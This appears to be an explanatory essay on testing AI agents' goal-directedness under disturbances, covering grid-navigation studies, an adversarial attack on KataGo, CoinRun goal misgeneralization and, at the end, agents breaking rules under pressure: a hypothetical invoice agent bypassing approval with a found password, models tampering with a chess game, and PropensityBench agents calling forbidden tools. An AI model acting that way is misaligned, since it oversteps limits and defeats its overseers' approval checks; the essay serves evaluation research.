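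An average over many random disturbances can also miss a narrow weakness. Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, proposed measuring the smallest disturbance that can knock a system out of its state, which marks the "thinnest site" of the basin. For A this is a push of 1, and for B a push of 10. A and B can be pushed in only one direction, so the two measures agree on which is sturdier, but an agent faces many kinds of disturbance. The invoice agent might cope with long outages, misspelled names and missing attachments, and still fail if a supplier writes the day before the month. If such cases make up one in a thousand possible disturbances, 500 random draws will miss all of them about 61% of the time, so finding them takes a deliberate search.

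### Subtracting the effect of chance

Lee and McShea built a correction for chance into their measure of persistence. They count how many of a system's moves bring it nearer to the goal, and compare this with random movement:

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system nearer, and R is the probability that a random move would do so. A system that always moves nearer scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0 on average.

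R depends on the surroundings. On a grid where a system can move up, down, left or right, two of the four moves from most open points lead nearer to the goal, so R is 0.5. From a point directly in line with the goal, only one does, so R is 0.25. At one point beside the edge of Lee and McShea's example grid, R is 0.33. In a corner, every available move leads nearer, so R is 1 and P is undefined. An agent there can appear to be heading for the goal merely because it has no other moves. An agent that makes four good moves out of ten does worse than chance where R is 0.5, but has a P of 0.2 where R is 0.25.

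Lee and McShea tried the measure on *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. They divided the channel into bands, recorded positions every half second, and calculated P for each band. In most bands, P was about 0.04. Since R was 0.5, about 52% of the moves were good, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Such a slight bias is easy to miss. The tester needs about 2,500 independent moves before a gap of two percentage points equals two standard errors. Someone who watched only 100 moves would probably conclude that the bacteria were swimming at random. But the bias adds up, and after 1,000 moves of equal length a bacterium would on average be 40 moves nearer to the source. A tester who examines each step separately may find almost no goal-directedness in a system that reaches its target quite reliably over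 a long run.

Their separate measure of plasticity uses whole journeys. They plot path length against starting distance and divide 1 by the slope of the line. A system that always takes the shortest path scores 1, because each extra unit of distance adds one unit of path. The bacteria travelled 1.4 extra units for each extra unit of distance from one finishing line and 2.0 for another, so they scored 0.71 and 0.50. These scores cover only the bacteria that arrived while the camera was running, which probably favoured short journeys. A tester who times only an agent's successful runs faces the same problem.

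Lee and McShea calculate persistence band by band because the system may behave quite differently at different distances. They imagine a blindfolded person trying to find a pizza in a large field. He heads for it when he is within 10 metres and can smell it, but has no idea where to go when he is farther away. Suppose his persistence is 0.6 within 10 metres and 0 beyond that, and he makes 100 moves inside that range and 400 outside it. Pooling all the moves gives 0.12, which is wrong for every part of the field. The pooled figure would also change if the tester started him closer, even though his sense of smell and his appetite stayed the same.

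In a real version of this test, a volunteer used one fingertip to search for a heat source under a metal plate. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 centimetres apart, and he searched it 40 times. On average he first felt the heat from 3.9 grid units away, and his persistence was clearly higher within that distance. Out to 11 or 12 units, his scores varied between 0.08 and 0.47. They did not fall to zero where he could not feel the heat, partly because he could see the plate's edges and tended to search away from them.

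The scores became negative at 12 to 14 units and were extremely high beyond 14. Lee and McShea attributed the negative scores to having only eight and ten moves in those two bands, and the high ones to small samples and the influence of the edges. Testers often have the least data at the far end of a response curve, where they most want to know the answer. It is better to plan extra runs there than to spread runs evenly.

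### A language model on a grid

The behavioural half of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes many of these precautions. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, cross a square grid to a goal one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, they generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. They ended a run when the agent had taken 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route. Their main score, accuracy, is the share of moves that lie on a shortest route.

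Accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. More than half of that loss came between sizes 9 and 11, and almost none between 13 and 15. As the researchers added walls, accuracy fell from 100% on open floor to 84.4% at a density of 0.8, and then to 66.6% in the full mazes. Accuracy fell more in that last step than in the previous four combined. Anyone who had stopped at 0.8 and extrapolated linearly would have expected about 80% in the mazes.

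These figures describe single moves, and a curve of completed journeys may have a different shape. Each step away from the goal adds two steps to the journey, because the agent has to reverse it. Under the 1.5 limit, an agent that makes errors of this kind arrives in time only if at least five in six of its moves are good, or about 83%. An agent whose accuracy falls from 84% to 67% therefore goes from barely arriving in time to running out of time well short of the goal. Because a moderate decline in move accuracy can sharply reduce the number of completed journeys, a tester should state which measure she has plotted.

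The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which made the grids harder. Across 300 matched pairs for each change, they found no significant difference in success or accuracy. This is reasonable evidence that the agent has no strong preference for a direction, such as always trying to go right first. It is weaker evidence about how the agent handles unfamiliar grids, because the original grids were random and rotating a random grid produces another of much the same sort.

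A smaller change visibly affected the agent's behaviour. In one set of grids the agent had to pick up a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

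Accuracy in these grids was 97.2%, so the 75% of wrong moves that led towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves. If a random wrong move would lead towards the key half the time, Lee and McShea's formula gives a persistence towards the key of 0.5 among the wrong moves. That is a real pull, but it rarely decided where the agent ended up. In further grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without the key.

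The useless key blocks nothing and lengthens no route, so it is a disturbance of size zero by any measure of difficulty. But it revealed a second attraction that the researchers would not have found by adding walls.

Hiding part of the grid made far more difference than rotating it. The researchers let the agent see only the cells within three cells of it and those it had seen before. GPT-OSS-20B then walked into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The researchers dropped this condition because they could not tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of skill or a lack of goal-directedness. Testing only rotated and reflected grids would not have revealed these mistakes.

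### Shapes of curve

In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew full curves for agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping on a simulated website called WebShop. They damaged the model itself, by deleting parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely, so their results can't show how an agent copes with changes in its surroundings, such as a broken tool or a missing object. But they measured success at several strengths of each kind of damage, which few studies of disturbed surroundings have done, and their curves show the main shapes clearly. All their agents used one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

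The table gives success rates on ALFWorld. "Channels" are parallel streams of numbers inside each layer of the model. The first three rows are for an agent with ordinary training, and the last is for one trained with random noise added to its channels.

| Damage | Settings | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off random channels | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5% | 87.6, 83.0, 79.8, 71.5, 63.5, 54.6 |
| Deleting individual weights | 0, 10, 30, 50, 70% | 87.6, 88.0, 87.4, 84.3, 41.1 |
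| Removing the least important channels | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20% | 87.6, 83.8, 72.4, 59.6, 41.7 |
| The same, after training with noise | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20% | 89.1, 83.5, 77.3, 67.9, 23.7 |

In the first row, success declines gradually with each extra percentage point. A tester who had measured only the first three settings would have seen the direction but underestimated the later decline, because the losses grow from about 4 points per step to about 8 or 9.

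Deleting up to half the weights in the affected layers hardly changed success, partly because the deletion method adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. With 70% deleted, success was less than half its normal rate. A test that stopped at 50% would have produced four nearly equal success rates and missed the drop. Locating the drop more precisely would take further runs between 50% and 70%. On WebShop, success was 57.0% with the undamaged model, 56.7% with weights stored in 8 bits each, 45.2% with 6 bits and 9.6% with 4.

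Some curves go down and come up again. If the payment service stalls for five seconds, the invoice agent may wait. If it stalls for forty seconds, the agent may assume that the payment failed, send it again and pay the supplier twice. If the service is down for a whole day, the agent may tell the manager and pay correctly the next morning. A test with only the shortest and longest delays would miss the double payment. Small samples can also produce uneven points, as in the far bands of the heat-source experiment, so the tester should repeat an odd result with new tasks before explaining it.

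At extreme settings nearly every curve reaches the floor, so scores there are of little use for ranking agents. With 4-bit weights, all four training methods that Wang and colleagues compared left WebShop success below 10%, including their own method, which had done best at the milder settings. Very mild settings are almost as uninformative for comparing agents, because each agent does about as well as it does undisturbed. Most of the runs belong at the settings in between, where success is changing.

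The agents' ranking reverses between the last two rows of the table. With 15% of channels removed, the agent trained with noise had a higher success rate than the ordinary agent (67.9% against 59.6%), but with 20% removed its rate was much lower (23.7% against 41.7%). Which agent breaks first therefore depends on the success rate the tester requires. If she requires at least 65%, the ordinary agent breaks between 10% and 15% removal, and the noise-trained agent between 15% and 20%. If she requires only 30%, the noise-trained agent still breaks between 15% and 20%, but the ordinary agent doesn't break within the tested range. A tester who sets the required rate after seeing the curves can choose which agent looks more robust, so she should write it down beforehand, along with the disturbance magnitudes.

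## Why an agent fails under a large disturbance

Suppose the invoice agent reliably pays suppliers when the payment service is down for up to an hour, but the suppliers get no money when an outage lasts three days. The response curve shows where the agent failed but not why. It may have been following a script, such as "retry until the end of the day", that has no step for a long outage. It may have been trying to get the suppliers paid and failed to find the company's other payment route. Or it may have been working towards something that normally accompanies payment, such as an empty list of unpaid invoices, and emptied the list by marking every invoice as settled.

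The curve drops the same way in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The company can add a step to a script or teach an agent a missing skill, but an agent that wants an empty list will get better at emptying it as its skills improve. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) points out that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

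### A routine that suits the usual conditions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compares two tic-tac-toe players. One looks up its move for each position in a table. The other uses minimax, a procedure that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best worst-case result. Both play identically under the normal rules. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly because it takes the rules into account as well as the position, while the table player loses to almost anybody.

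A tester could try all 5,478 positions that can arise in tic-tac-toe and find no difference between the players, because she would be varying the opponent's moves but not the rules. Shah thinks that calling an agent goal-directed should let us predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. He doesn't count "follow this particular table" as a goal, though he admits that he has no theoretical way to decide what counts as one.

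Reversing the rule would not distinguish the table from a minimax player with the old rule built in. The minimax player would make the same moves as the table and lose, because it would still be trying to get three in a row. Closing off one square mid-game would distinguish them. The table has no entry for a board with a closed square, but the minimax player could still work out its best route to three in a row.

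The most famous natural example of a routine comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the usual story, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold while she checks inside, then comes out and drags it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and checks again. One observer got a wasp to do this forty times. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told the story in a 1963 book about the brain, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett repeated it over three decades. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

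Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre reported forty repeats in 1879, but in a second colony of the same species, wasps began dragging the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the test on another species, and their wasp dropped the extra check after a handful of removals on each of three days. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his apparent source described it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

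In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as fifteen positions between 2 and 8 centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the check all fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Walter Teschner found that one species of a related genus, *Ammophila*, repeated itself three or four times at most, while another kept going for up to twenty. An experimenter who stopped after two removals would have called nearly all of these insects rigid, but more trials would have changed that verdict for many of them.

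The repeated visit may also have a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow, so they have to learn a new movement before they can skip the visit. Brockmann thought the repetition helps keep prey from getting stuck in the entrance. A step that the invoice agent repeats may also have a use, and an observer would need to find out what the step does before calling it pointless.

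A wasp can also be rigid in one task and flexible in another. The species that repeated its check up to twenty times looks after several nests at once. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in artificial nests and found that the wasp adjusted how much food she brought for the rest of that day and the next. A tester who moved only the prey at the threshold would not have seen this flexibility.

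Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that wasp-like agents can still be dangerous. He contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a separate goal directs a general ability to plan, with "messy" goal-directedness, which arises from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb. He places people somewhere in the middle. A bond trader who does very well on instinct may do badly in another market, and most people sometimes snack without planning to. People still seek power and do a great deal of harm.

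Brittleness makes some dangers less likely. Carlsmith suggests that an agent which behaves well only as a strategy for gaining power later may need cleaner goal-directedness than one which is simply helpful. The strategic agent has to keep calculating whether good behaviour still serves its purpose, and stop behaving well when it doesn't. If the invoice agent fails whenever a form changes, it is less likely to sustain a long deception. It could still do serious damage in conditions that suit its habits.

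### A goal without the ability to reach it

Game-playing programs illustrate failure through lack of ability well, because there is little doubt about what they are trying to do. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. This program could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

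Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, which kept that territory from counting under the scoring rules in force, and KataGo passed too early and lost. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, so KataGo could also be described as playing to win under slightly different rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

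So the researchers trained a second attacker against the protected program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, which is a loss under any scoring rules. The attack worked just as well with the protection switched off, and modified forms of it still worked after KataGo's developers trained later versions to resist it.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
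|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, attacker retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, attacker retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| May 2024, new attacker | 65,536 | 56% |

The attacker was a terrible Go player. Human amateurs beat it easily, although it beat KataGo, a program that beat the best professionals. If disturbances are measured by the opponent's playing strength, the attacker would therefore count as a very small one. A tester who tried stronger and stronger opponents, which is the natural way to find a Go player's limits, would have been less likely to find the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years without reporting the weakness.

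Two observations suggest that KataGo was trying to win and misjudged the position. First, it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate collapsed only when the ring was nearly lost, often one move before the capture. Second, it lost less often when it searched more, which would not happen if the search were not aimed at winning. Its loss rate fell from 97.3% to 72%, a drop of about four standard errors even though the lower figure comes from only 50 games.

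Wang and colleagues also found signs of the misjudgement inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The network's internal activity was similar for both until its 26th layer, where a few channels diverged sharply. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games.

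Training KataGo on known attacks protected it against those attacks but not against variations of them. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only 32 positions per move. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even with a much deeper search. The developers added more attack positions in February 2024, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports another successful attacker, which built a larger, oblong ring.

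Training an agent on the disturbance it failed may not prepare it for others. If the invoice agent fails on a three-day outage and the company trains it on three-day outages, it may pass the same test next month and still fail when the bank rejects one payment in a batch.

### A different goal that usually coincides

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually ignored it and used the skills they had learned to reach the right-hand end instead, still dodging monsters on the way.

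That target was still uncertain, because an agent that always runs to the end might be moving right or heading for the wall there. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, so it was moving right. But the agent's critic, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

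The success rate alone would have hidden much of this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right scored just 3.63 percentage points lower, because most of the coins were in its path. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was seeking coins, since its small advantage could easily come from being better at staying alive.

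Langosco and colleagues also tested how much variety in training would prevent the problem by training agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares improved it further. Those few levels presumably helped so much because they were the only ones in which running right and fetching the coin earned different rewards. The other levels varied enormously in their terrain and monsters, but the agents could not learn from that variety which of the two they were supposed to do.

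Shah and his colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and varied how far the coin could be from the end. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to fetch them from anywhere in the level. A maze game required more variation in training. Langosco's team trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept going there when they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region near the corner during training and gradually enlarged that region. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

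In another maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, so whether the agent pursued the wrong goal depends on what the designers intended.

An agent can also learn to pursue an intermediate step as a goal. In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers changed the game to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

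*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) diagnosed failures more carefully by scoring each agent on the substitute target as well as the intended one. The researchers never rewarded the substitute during training. On levels where the two targets called for different behavior, the scores suggested that agents that missed the intended target were still capable enough to pursue the substitute. A tester can easily do the same with the invoice agent by recording both how often it ends the day with an empty list and how often the suppliers get paid.

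CoinRun is the standard example of an agent learning the wrong goal, but lack of ability may also have contributed to the agent's failure. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level, the one thing it had never seen in training.

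Trinh and colleagues then trained separate programs to decide when the agent should ask. A program given the screen image made the agent ask in 11.4% of time steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal features made it ask in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They concluded that the agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin. If so, the agent was good at running right but had never learned to detect coins, rather than detecting them and running right anyway. Both explanations would then fit the same agent.

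### Follow-up tests

A tester who suspects a routine can compare how well two kinds of model predict the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this for paths τ across a grid:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first line gives the probability of the path if the system is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals R. The second gives the probability of the path if the system is following a fixed rule that turns what it sees into a move, averaged over possible rules, or devices, d. The weights η are the prior probabilities of each goal and rule. If the path is more probable under the first line than under the second but earns little reward, the system is probably pursuing the wrong goal.

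The researchers tested this calculation on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. One set came from a traveller that always went to the goal's old location, even after the goal had moved. The other came from a traveller that wandered at random until it reached a familiar route, then followed it. The calculation gave a probability above 0.999 that the first traveller was a goal-seeker and about 0.07 that the second was. These were easy cases, because the researchers had designed the travellers to be different. The calculation also requires a list of possible goals, which a tester can write for a grid but hardly for an agent with access to a company's email. In addition, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

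Helping the agent takes much less work. If the invoice agent was trying to pay suppliers and didn't know about the other payment route, a note describing it should solve the problem. If it was trying to empty the list, the note may make little difference, and the list will probably end up empty under other disturbances too. If it was following a script, it may not reach any outcome consistently once conditions depart from the script.

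Giving an agent more help does not always show why it fails. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that GPT-OSS-20B kept making mistakes on partly hidden grids even when its reasoning effort was set to high and it could see its earlier reasoning. Its reasoning focused almost entirely on the next step and hardly ever considered its past moves.

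### Comparing results with abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by measuring each ability on its own. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

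E[R_actual] is the agent's average return, or score, on the whole task, and E[R_random] is the average from choosing actions at random. E[R_best] is the average the agent could achieve if it fully used its measured abilities. A GD of 1 means the agent did as well as those abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A GD above 1 would mean the tester had underestimated the abilities.

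The tasks took place in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. A reading of an 8-centimetre block was typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and averaging four readings would cut the error to 0.4 centimetres.

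With four blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest pair makes one of 17. Suppose one model measures the blocks accurately enough to average 16.8 centimetres but actually averages 16.5. It gains 1.5 centimetres over a random pair out of a possible 1.8, so its GD is 0.83. Another model measures less accurately and averages 16.2 centimetres, which is the most its measurements allow. Its GD is 1, although its towers are shorter.

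To estimate the best achievable score, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they took a real set of blocks, added errors from the model's record to the heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height.

The other tasks used the same approach. In one, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that each action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt it. The last task combined all the earlier tasks, starting with unknown heights.

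Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, now several generations old. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

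The goal-directedness scores depended on how well each model performed relative to what its separate abilities predicted. No model built towers perfectly amid interruptions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built about as well as predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but did no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

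Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better at the two-block task when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed. The researchers also considered whether the models were merely struggling with long conversations. When they led the Gemini models through the separate steps in one continuous conversation, the results were generally better than on the undivided task, so length could not be the whole explanation.

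A tester's natural next step is to calculate GD at each disturbance magnitude. Suppose the invoice agent's success falls from 95% to 50% as outages get longer. If its GD stays near 1, it is probably doing what it can with limited skills. If its GD falls too, it has the necessary skills but isn't using them, and the tester needs to find out why.

The GD score alone can't show why an agent failed, because Everitt and colleagues measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been careless, or it may have been pursuing another aim from its training, such as keeping its answers short. A CoinRun agent running past the coin would likewise get a low score, and the score wouldn't show that it was skilfully running right.

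The measured abilities may also be wrong. The researchers assumed that models make a fuller effort on short tasks than on long ones. If a model holds back on both, its abilities will seem lower than they are and its GD will be too high. The researchers also excluded runs that a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred. The smaller models occasionally had such runs, and excluding them may have made those models look better, since many of the runs were probably failures.

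The distinction between effort and ability may not hold for some agents. Carlsmith imagines two equally fit and intelligent people who apply to work on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Bob would probably be worse at the job however hard he tried, because his compassion would keep distracting him. It is unclear whether the best Bob's abilities allow should mean his best with the compassion or without it.

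### Reading the agent's beliefs

An agent may also make a wrong move because it is mistaken about its surroundings. Someone who walks to a shop that closed last year is acting sensibly on an outdated belief, but an observer who knew only where the open shops were would think he was wandering. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried to allow for this by decoding GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid from its internal activations.

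The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts what a cell contains from the model's activations and the cell's coordinates. They applied it to every cell to produce a complete map. The probe identified around 70% of cells correctly. The maps usually marked the right cells as the agent and the goal, but often marked neighbouring cells as well, and they showed walls poorly. To get a single route, the researchers took the most probable location for the agent and for the goal and worked out the best moves between them.

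On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the agent's mistakes came from a faulty picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. This explanation was weakest under the largest disturbances. The share was 88.4% on grids with few walls but only 37.4% in full mazes, where the agent made the most mistakes.

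The decoded map was also a worse guide to the agent's moves than the real grid. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were right on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real grid. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid. The agent evidently had information that the probe missed, so some of its apparent mistaken beliefs may be decoding errors. Allowing several possible locations for the agent and the goal accounts for more of the moves, but it also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

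It is also unclear whether the agent used the information the probe found. The researchers moved the agent or the goal on the grid and copied activations from one version of the grid into the model's processing of the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once always did. The information that guides the agent's moves may therefore be spread across many layers, and decoding a map from one layer doesn't show that the agent uses that map to choose its moves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

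Even an accurate map of the agent's beliefs would not show what the agent was aiming for. The researchers worked out the best moves towards the square that the prompt named as the goal, so they assumed the agent's target and tested only whether its moves made sense given the map. The other 42% of wrong moves might be slips, probe errors, or steps towards something else that attracted the agent, as the useless key did.

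## Harmful goal pursuit that ordinary disturbances do not bring out

Suppose again that the invoice agent needs a manager's approval for each payment but could bypass this with the administrator's password in the shared folder. A tester delays the approvals by ten minutes, then by an hour. Each time, the agent waits and then pays correctly. Her results fit equally well with an agent that would never use the password and one that would use it if a delay mattered more.

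### While a permitted route stays open

The argument that harmful goal pursuit can lie outside the tested range has four steps.

1. An agent that is willing to break a rule has little reason to do so while a permitted route works well. Its training, the warnings in its instructions or the risk of detection usually make the forbidden route less attractive.
2. A disturbance that leaves the permitted route in good order therefore draws the same behaviour from this agent as from one that would never break the rule.
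3. The two agents act differently only when the permitted route becomes costly or closes, or when something threatens the agent's goal or its own continued operation.
4. Tests built from typical, solvable disturbances seldom create those conditions. Some exclude them on purpose, as AgentPerturb does by keeping only edits that leave a way to succeed.

Suppose the forbidden route always works and the permitted route works with probability p. If the agent would give up at most a chance c of success to avoid breaking the rule, it breaks the rule whenever p < 1 − c. A mild test that keeps p above 1 − c would therefore miss the agent's willingness to break the rule.

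| Chance that the permitted route works | c = 0.05 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.9 | Never breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | complies | complies | complies | complies |
| 90% | breaks rule | complies | complies | complies |
| 50% | breaks rule | breaks rule | complies | complies |
| 0% | breaks rule | breaks rule | breaks rule | complies |

If the tester never lets p fall below 90%, she catches the first agent but can't tell the other three apart. Language models may not weigh their options this neatly, but the argument requires only that each agent has some threshold.

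Waiting for severe conditions to occur by chance is slow. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) gave three small language models a repetitive task in which a tool failed at a set rate, from one call in five down to one in 10,000. Random sampling produced no failures at the three lowest rates, so Mao ran a second experiment that guaranteed one. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A tester who wants to know what the invoice agent does when every permitted route is closed therefore has to close those routes deliberately.

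Mao describes a chess experiment, published by Palisade Research in 2025, in which researchers put language models in losing positions against a strong chess program. In a substantial share of trials, models trained to reason at length tampered with the game instead of losing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after the researchers hinted that normal play would not succeed. Without the hint, the experiment would not have distinguished these two models from a model that never cheats.

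### A permitted tool that never works

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) completely blocked the permitted way to finish a job. They gave each agent two tools for the job, one permitted and one forbidden. They warned the agent against the forbidden tool and described the damage it would do. That tool represented a dangerous capability in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security or "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could do no real harm.

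The permitted tool returned an error every time, and the agent learned that the server, not its request, was at fault. It had up to 12 turns to work on the job. The researchers then sent it up to 12 messages, each more pressing than the last, and allowed up to 12 further turns after each one. In the runs about time, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Other runs applied financial losses, offers of power, shrinking resources, threats to the agent itself, or assurances that fewer people were checking its work. Combining the 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure produced 5,874 tasks. A run ended when the agent called the forbidden tool or the messages ran out.

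Across twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of runs before any pressure message and 46.9% by the end. The table shows how the rate rose for four of them. The first and last columns are reported rates, and the middle columns are estimates made by multiplying each model's final rate by the share of its failures that had occurred by that level.

| Model | No pressure | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 8 | Level 12 |
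|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 7% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 14% | 22% | 36% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 31% | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 58% | 77% | 78% | 79% |

Without pressure, the first three models were almost indistinguishable. By the last level, one was using the forbidden tool in about an eighth of runs, another in nearly half and the third in more than three quarters. This is the pattern we would expect if the argument is right. All four models are well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but it is still instructive that the three differed so much under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro is different because a tester would have caught it without sending any messages.

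The permitted tool was broken even in the runs without pressure. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of pressure when the permitted tool is broken, but not the effect of the broken tool itself. A tester could measure that by adding runs in which the tool works.

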